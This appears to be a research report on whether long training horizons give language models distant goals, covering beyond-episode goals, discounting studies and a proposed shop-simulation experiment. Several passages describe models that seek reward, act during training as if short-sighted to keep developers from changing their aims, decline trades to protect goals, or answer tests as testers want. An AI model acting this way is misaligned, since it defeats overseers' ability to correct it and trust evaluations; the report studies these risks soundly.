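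The direction of a forecast's effect on the outcome also matters. According to *Performative Prediction*, traffic forecasts can defeat themselves, because drivers avoid a road where they expect a jam. If the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8*p*, where *p* is the forecast probability, a forecast of 50 percent has the best expected score, 0.25 (lower is better), while a forecast of 100 percent scores 0.90. The forecaster gains nothing from an extreme forecast, because drivers' reactions would make it wrong.

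A forecast can match the outcome and still be bad for the people it concerns. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a learner can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and remain *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. It adds that these predictions are not always desirable. In medicine, a prediction may be meant to prevent what it predicts, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to steer an outcome.

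The bank's forecaster has an incentive to influence the world even though its causal chain length is 1, so the incentive doesn't require a chain of the agent's own actions. It doesn't require a long wait either, because the scores would be the same if the bank run came within an hour. It does require an audience whose response affects the forecaster's score during training. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasters on questions that had already resolved, which removes the incentive because no forecast can change a past event.

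Even so, this incentive alone doesn't give the forecaster a distant goal. It could learn to round its forecasts up without representing the bank's customers. If it did learn to aim for a bank run, its training would still have given it no practice in arranging a series of actions to cause one.

### What training can punish

Under Carlsmith's calendar limit, six months of training can't directly punish a model for neglecting anything that happens more than six months after it acted. The limit is the same for a manager that sets a million prices in those months as for an adviser that sets one. A thirty-day outcome window shortens the limit to thirty days.

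The limit applies to what training punishes, so a model can still come to care about what happens later. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible in those ten minutes may behave the same as one that wants as many as possible over all time. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected for concern about the next trillion years, although some people have that concern.

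In a comment printed with Carlsmith's post, a reader objects to inferring what training incentivizes from the definition of an incentivized episode. Events after the episode can't cause updates, the reader argues, but updates caused by events within it can still favour goals that extend beyond it. Suppose developers had excellent tools for reading a network's internal activity and rewarded patterns that indicate concern about the next century. The reward would arrive today but push the model to care about the next century. The reader suggests the name "incentivizing episode", since the period contains the causes of the updates but not necessarily everything they encourage.

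Carlsmith concedes part of this in the post. Developers might reward an adviser today because they judge that its plan will increase profit in three years. If they judge well, he thinks it is natural to say that training directly pushes the adviser towards the longer goal. He still calls such a goal "beyond-episode", because the actual profit hasn't influenced any update. The dispute is partly about words, but the objection matters when someone uses the definition as evidence that long-term goals are unlikely, because the calendar limit rules out only one source of pressure and developers still have to check for others.

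This kind of training also shows that distant goals can be taught without late rewards. Carlsmith expects this training to become more common as tasks get longer, because a developer who waits a year for each profit figure will get few of them. But he warns that a prediction of success in three years may miss harmful side effects that the real outcome would reveal. Short-term judgements could therefore teach the wrong long-term goal more easily than late outcomes would. A model might also learn to please the judges and ignore the later profit.

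### Why goals may outrun the episode

One reason to expect a model's goals to outlast the reward is that goals don't usually have a time limit. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. As Carlsmith points out, a natural goal for it to learn is to solve the problem, and that goal doesn't make a solution worthless in the sixth minute. Making the model indifferent to everything after the five minutes would take extra work.

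Training does discourage a model from giving up reward for a later gain. In Carlsmith's example, a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century gets no credit for a solution. Developers can deliberately create such conflicts by offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and training against that choice. This works best before the model understands how training works. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might decline the trade to keep developers from changing its goal.

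Carlsmith also thinks the way a model measures time makes goals that run past the episode somewhat more likely. The episode's limit is set in calendar time, but a model may track "model time", which might consist of tokens, clicks or steps in a simulator. An assistant trained with a budget of 100 clicks could learn to finish within 100 clicks without learning whether those clicks should take a minute or a month.

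The adviser never experiences the thirty-day wait, and the late profit affects its network only through a training update. If the prompt doesn't mention the thirty days, the adviser may never connect its task with a month. But the manager sees new stock levels and new customers every morning, and can observe how its earlier prices turned out.

Carlsmith also believes that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals at least somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes would get used to reasoning about later consequences and get better at predicting them. It might also think more about the future, so there would be more far-off outcomes that could become its goals. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He doesn't know how to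 justify it, and doubts that "five minutes" is a simpler limit for a network to learn than "a month".

His month-long episode could contain one action or a thousand, and the reasons he gives don't apply equally to both. An adviser that acts only once can still become better at predicting a month of sales, but a habit of returning to a distant aim seems much more likely to develop in an agent that acts many times while pursuing it. His argument therefore supports a larger effect from long episodes with many interacting decisions than from a long wait alone, though he doesn't draw this distinction.

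Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, was more reassuring on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. He expects developers to run reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most, so by default he predicts that models will learn to seek reward within that time. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. He doesn't think we can rule out that short-term deception in training could generalise to longer tasks, but he doesn't expect it by default. His prediction depends on how long training episodes last, so it would need revision if developers began to train on outcomes that take a year.

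### Reward for which copies, and until when

A model that seeks reward for its own sake could want it only for the current episode, or for every copy of itself running on the same weights. There are reasons to expect the broader aim early in training. The text that models learn from usually refers to an AI system by a single name, and developers then train the system to have a consistent character across conversations, so the model may come to think of "itself" as all the copies together.

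Training penalizes the broader aim when episodes affect one another. Suppose two copies work on the same code, and each receives a reward for its own part. If one copy helps the other, it loses 0.2 of its own reward and the other gains 0.5. A model that seeks reward for all copies will help, but the update to the helping copy's actions counts only the loss of 0.2. Many such updates could narrow what the model wants. They could also teach it to act during training as if it cared only about the current episode, so that developers don't change its broader aim. If episodes never affect one another, training may put no pressure on the broader aim.

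Caring about more episodes is different from caring about later times. A "calendar-time myopic" model might want reward for every copy running this week and not care about reward after that. It would help another copy today even though it would lose reward for doing so. It would also have no reason to hide its aim during training, because any change to its goals would take effect after the period it cares about.

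Researchers who weighed these considerations have published tentative odds for near-future models that seek reward:

| What the model seeks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward within the current episode | 55% |
| Reward beyond it, while protecting that aim from training | 25% |
| Reward beyond it, without protecting that aim | 20% |

They favour the current episode mainly because they expect training episodes to interact and think near-future models will not be very good at protecting their aims. The remaining 45 percent is too large to assume that reward-seeking stops at the end of the episode. These are personal estimates, and they apply only to models that seek reward.

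People also disagree about whether current models do so. In the LessWrong discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one commenter argues that a model that aimed only for reward on the current episode would be much less trustworthy and useful than the models people use every day. Another replies that this argument relies too heavily on personal experience, and that other users have had quite different experiences.

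### How patient are language models?

Researchers have measured time preferences in finished models by offering them imaginary money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and another amount, from half to thirty times as much, after one to sixty months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The usual formula is

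*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay and a larger *k* means less patience. The formula fitted better as models grew larger, while ordinary exponential discounting fitted worse.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found values of *k* below 0.005 for a large language model, compared with about 0.013 for people. With delays measured in days, $100 due in thirty days is worth about $72 today to someone with a *k* of 0.013, and at least $87 to a model with a *k* below 0.005. The seven models in *Artificial Finance* (2025) also tended to be more patient than the people they were compared with, who came from 53 countries.

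But these answers are often inconsistent. Several of the models in *Artificial Finance* appeared to value money more the later it arrived, which makes little economic sense. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't follow the expected pattern, in which a larger premium or a shorter wait makes waiting more attractive.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take deadlines into account. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. Their main model, the small Qwen3-4B, still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. Among 30 models, only some from leading developers chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. A model that chooses a larger, later payment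 can therefore seem patient even if it isn't considering when the payment would arrive.

Some models may just be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model writes that it has no use for money and estimated its answer from common human behaviour. This explanation is not reliable evidence of how the model reached its answer, but a system trained on human text could plausibly imitate people.

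Better evidence that a model can have a general time preference comes from changing its internal activity. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. They averaged the network's activity for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference to the network's activity, or subtracted it, while the model made choices about money. They had not used these choices to calculate the difference.

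On average, across delays from an hour to ten years, a later payment had to be 2.67 times as large as an immediate one for the unmodified model to choose it. Pushing the model towards long-term answers reduced this ratio to 1.12, and pushing it towards short-term answers raised it to 8.34. Random changes of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects. A moderate push towards long-term answers also improved one measure of performance on a travel-planning test, but a very strong push made it worse.

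So something in at least one model affects how it weighs time across different tasks. Mráz and Shenk caution that the difference may also reflect how abstract or urgent the answers are, because long-term answers tend to be more abstract. None of these studies compares models trained on short and long outcomes, so we can't tell from them where the preferences came from.

### Does a longer training horizon carry over?

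Research on long tasks has mostly focused on whether models can finish them. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) examines what fails first as tasks require more steps, and what can compensate. It treats the number of steps, the amount of text a model can attend to and the model's memory as separate quantities. It studies models' ability rather than their motivation.

Training on longer tasks improves performance on tasks outside the training set. *Tev* (2026) used 1,170 environments with long tasks, and its 27-billion-parameter model improved on separate tests of terminal use. It rewarded progress at each step, so the rewards were not especially late even though the tasks were long. *KLong* (2026) gradually extended the time limit during training, and its agent also did better on other coding tasks. But an agent with more time can also take more actions, so wall-clock delay and chain length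 probably increased together.

*h1* (2025) joined short problems into longer series and rewarded only the final result. Models trained on these series improved on harder mathematics tests. If a model works through a whole series in one reply, that reply counts as only one action under the rule used earlier. The experiment would then show that longer reasoning carries over to harder problems, but it would not have lengthened the wait for a reward or the chain of actions.

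A time-related habit learned in training can also carry over to new problems. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounted rewards during training so that longer answers earned less. On a set of school mathematics problems, this shortened two models' answers by 22 and 13 percent with little change in accuracy. Larger models also gave shorter answers on mathematics tests they had not trained on. But a model that has learned to write short answers hasn't necessarily become impatient about money or other later outcomes.

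In *‘Waiting impulsivity’ in isolation-reared and socially-reared rats*, rats became more willing over 28 sessions to wait for a larger reward. They may have become more patient, or they may only have learned how the task worked. We would have to test them on a new task to find out, and the same is true of AI systems.

None of these experiments changes the delay while holding the number of interacting actions fixed, and none measures whether the agent cares about later outcomes in a new setting. It is therefore still unknown whether delay or chain length affects motivation more.

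### A proposed two-by-two test

The following experiment, which is a proposal original to this report, would cross two delays with two chain lengths. Researchers would make four copies of one language model and train each in a simulated shop:

| | One price decision | Ten price decisions that affect one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit after 1 day** | One price in the morning | Ten prices during the day |
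| **Profit after 30 days** | One price on the first morning | A new price every three days |

The researchers would tell all four copies when the shop calculates its profit, because otherwise the adviser-like copies couldn't tell whether their results were a day or a month away. They would run the simulator at the same speed for every copy, so that none trained on older data than another. In a further control group, they could wait a real month before using one-day profits in training. According to the gradient calculation, this extra wait shouldn't change what the model learns if the program applies each reward to the policy that earned it.

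The rewards would have to match in average size, spread and how much a good policy can gain over a poor one. Thirty days of random sales normally produce more noise than one day, so the simulator would reduce the daily noise in the longer version. The developers would also count all the profit, without discounting later rewards. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from weaker or noisier rewards.

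Ten decisions also produce more text and may take longer to learn. The researchers could compare the copies after equal numbers of episodes, and again when each reaches 90 percent of the best possible profit. Another control group would set ten prices for ten unrelated products. Its chain length would also be 10, but the decisions' contributions would simply add up, so any difference between it and the ten-decision groups would come from interaction between the decisions. Shops and products would change often to make cues less useful.

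The researchers would then stop training and give every copy new tasks, such as running a laboratory or a farm. They could measure patience with choices like those in Mráz and Shenk, recording how much larger a later payment must be before the agent waits for it. Some questions would include a deadline, to check that the agent considers when the payment arrives.

If the agent makes these choices repeatedly, the test must also control what happens after each reward. Suppose the agent can get a reward of 1 after one day or 1.5 after thirty, and a new round starts as soon as it receives the reward. Taking the smaller reward every day yields 30 in thirty days, so even a perfectly patient agent should choose it. Experimenters who work with animals can add a pause after the smaller reward, as *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* describes. With a pause of twenty-nine days, both options take thirty days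 and the larger reward is better.

Agents could also show patience by continuing to wait while they are free to stop. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) measures waiting minute by minute and estimates what makes an agent give up. But each minute adds another decision, so practice with many decisions could look like patience. The main measure should therefore let the agent commit once.

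The other measure would be how much an agent pays to keep its options open. With the numbers from the supplier example, the agent could take one project worth 0.5 on average, or pay for access to three and pick the best after seeing their values. Picking the best of three is worth 0.25 more on average than having one. In a second version, the project is picked at random, so access to all three adds nothing. An agent that pays only when it will make the later choice is taking its own future action into account. One that pays in both versions has probably just learned to prefer having more projects.

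These prices would be easier to interpret in tasks with a known best answer. For example, the pricing, purchasing and scheduling tasks in *EconEvals* (2025) come from explicit economic models, so researchers can compare an agent's result with the best possible one.

The possible results would point to different explanations:

| Result in the new tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both thirty-day copies accept smaller later payments | Distant outcomes in training made the agent more patient |
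| Both ten-decision copies pay more to choose for themselves later | Interacting actions taught the agent to value its later choices |
| Only the copy with thirty days and ten decisions changes | The effect needs distant outcomes and interacting actions together |
| No copy differs from the untrained model | What the agents learned stayed within the shop |

If anything carries over from training, the copies with ten decisions should pay more for later choices, since only they practised making them. It is harder to predict which copies would become more patient, because training on thirty-day profit might teach a model that later results matter, or only that certain prices work.

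To test whether the agent's concern extends beyond the rewarded period, the researchers could offer a result on day 90 in exchange for a smaller loss on day 30. No copy would have been rewarded for anything after day 30, so if the trained agent were more willing to make this trade than the untrained model, that would suggest its concern extended beyond the rewarded period. The researchers would need several training runs in every group, because two runs of the same method can produce quite different agents. They would also need to vary the wording and the setting, because a model that detects a test of patience may give whichever answer it predicts the testers want.
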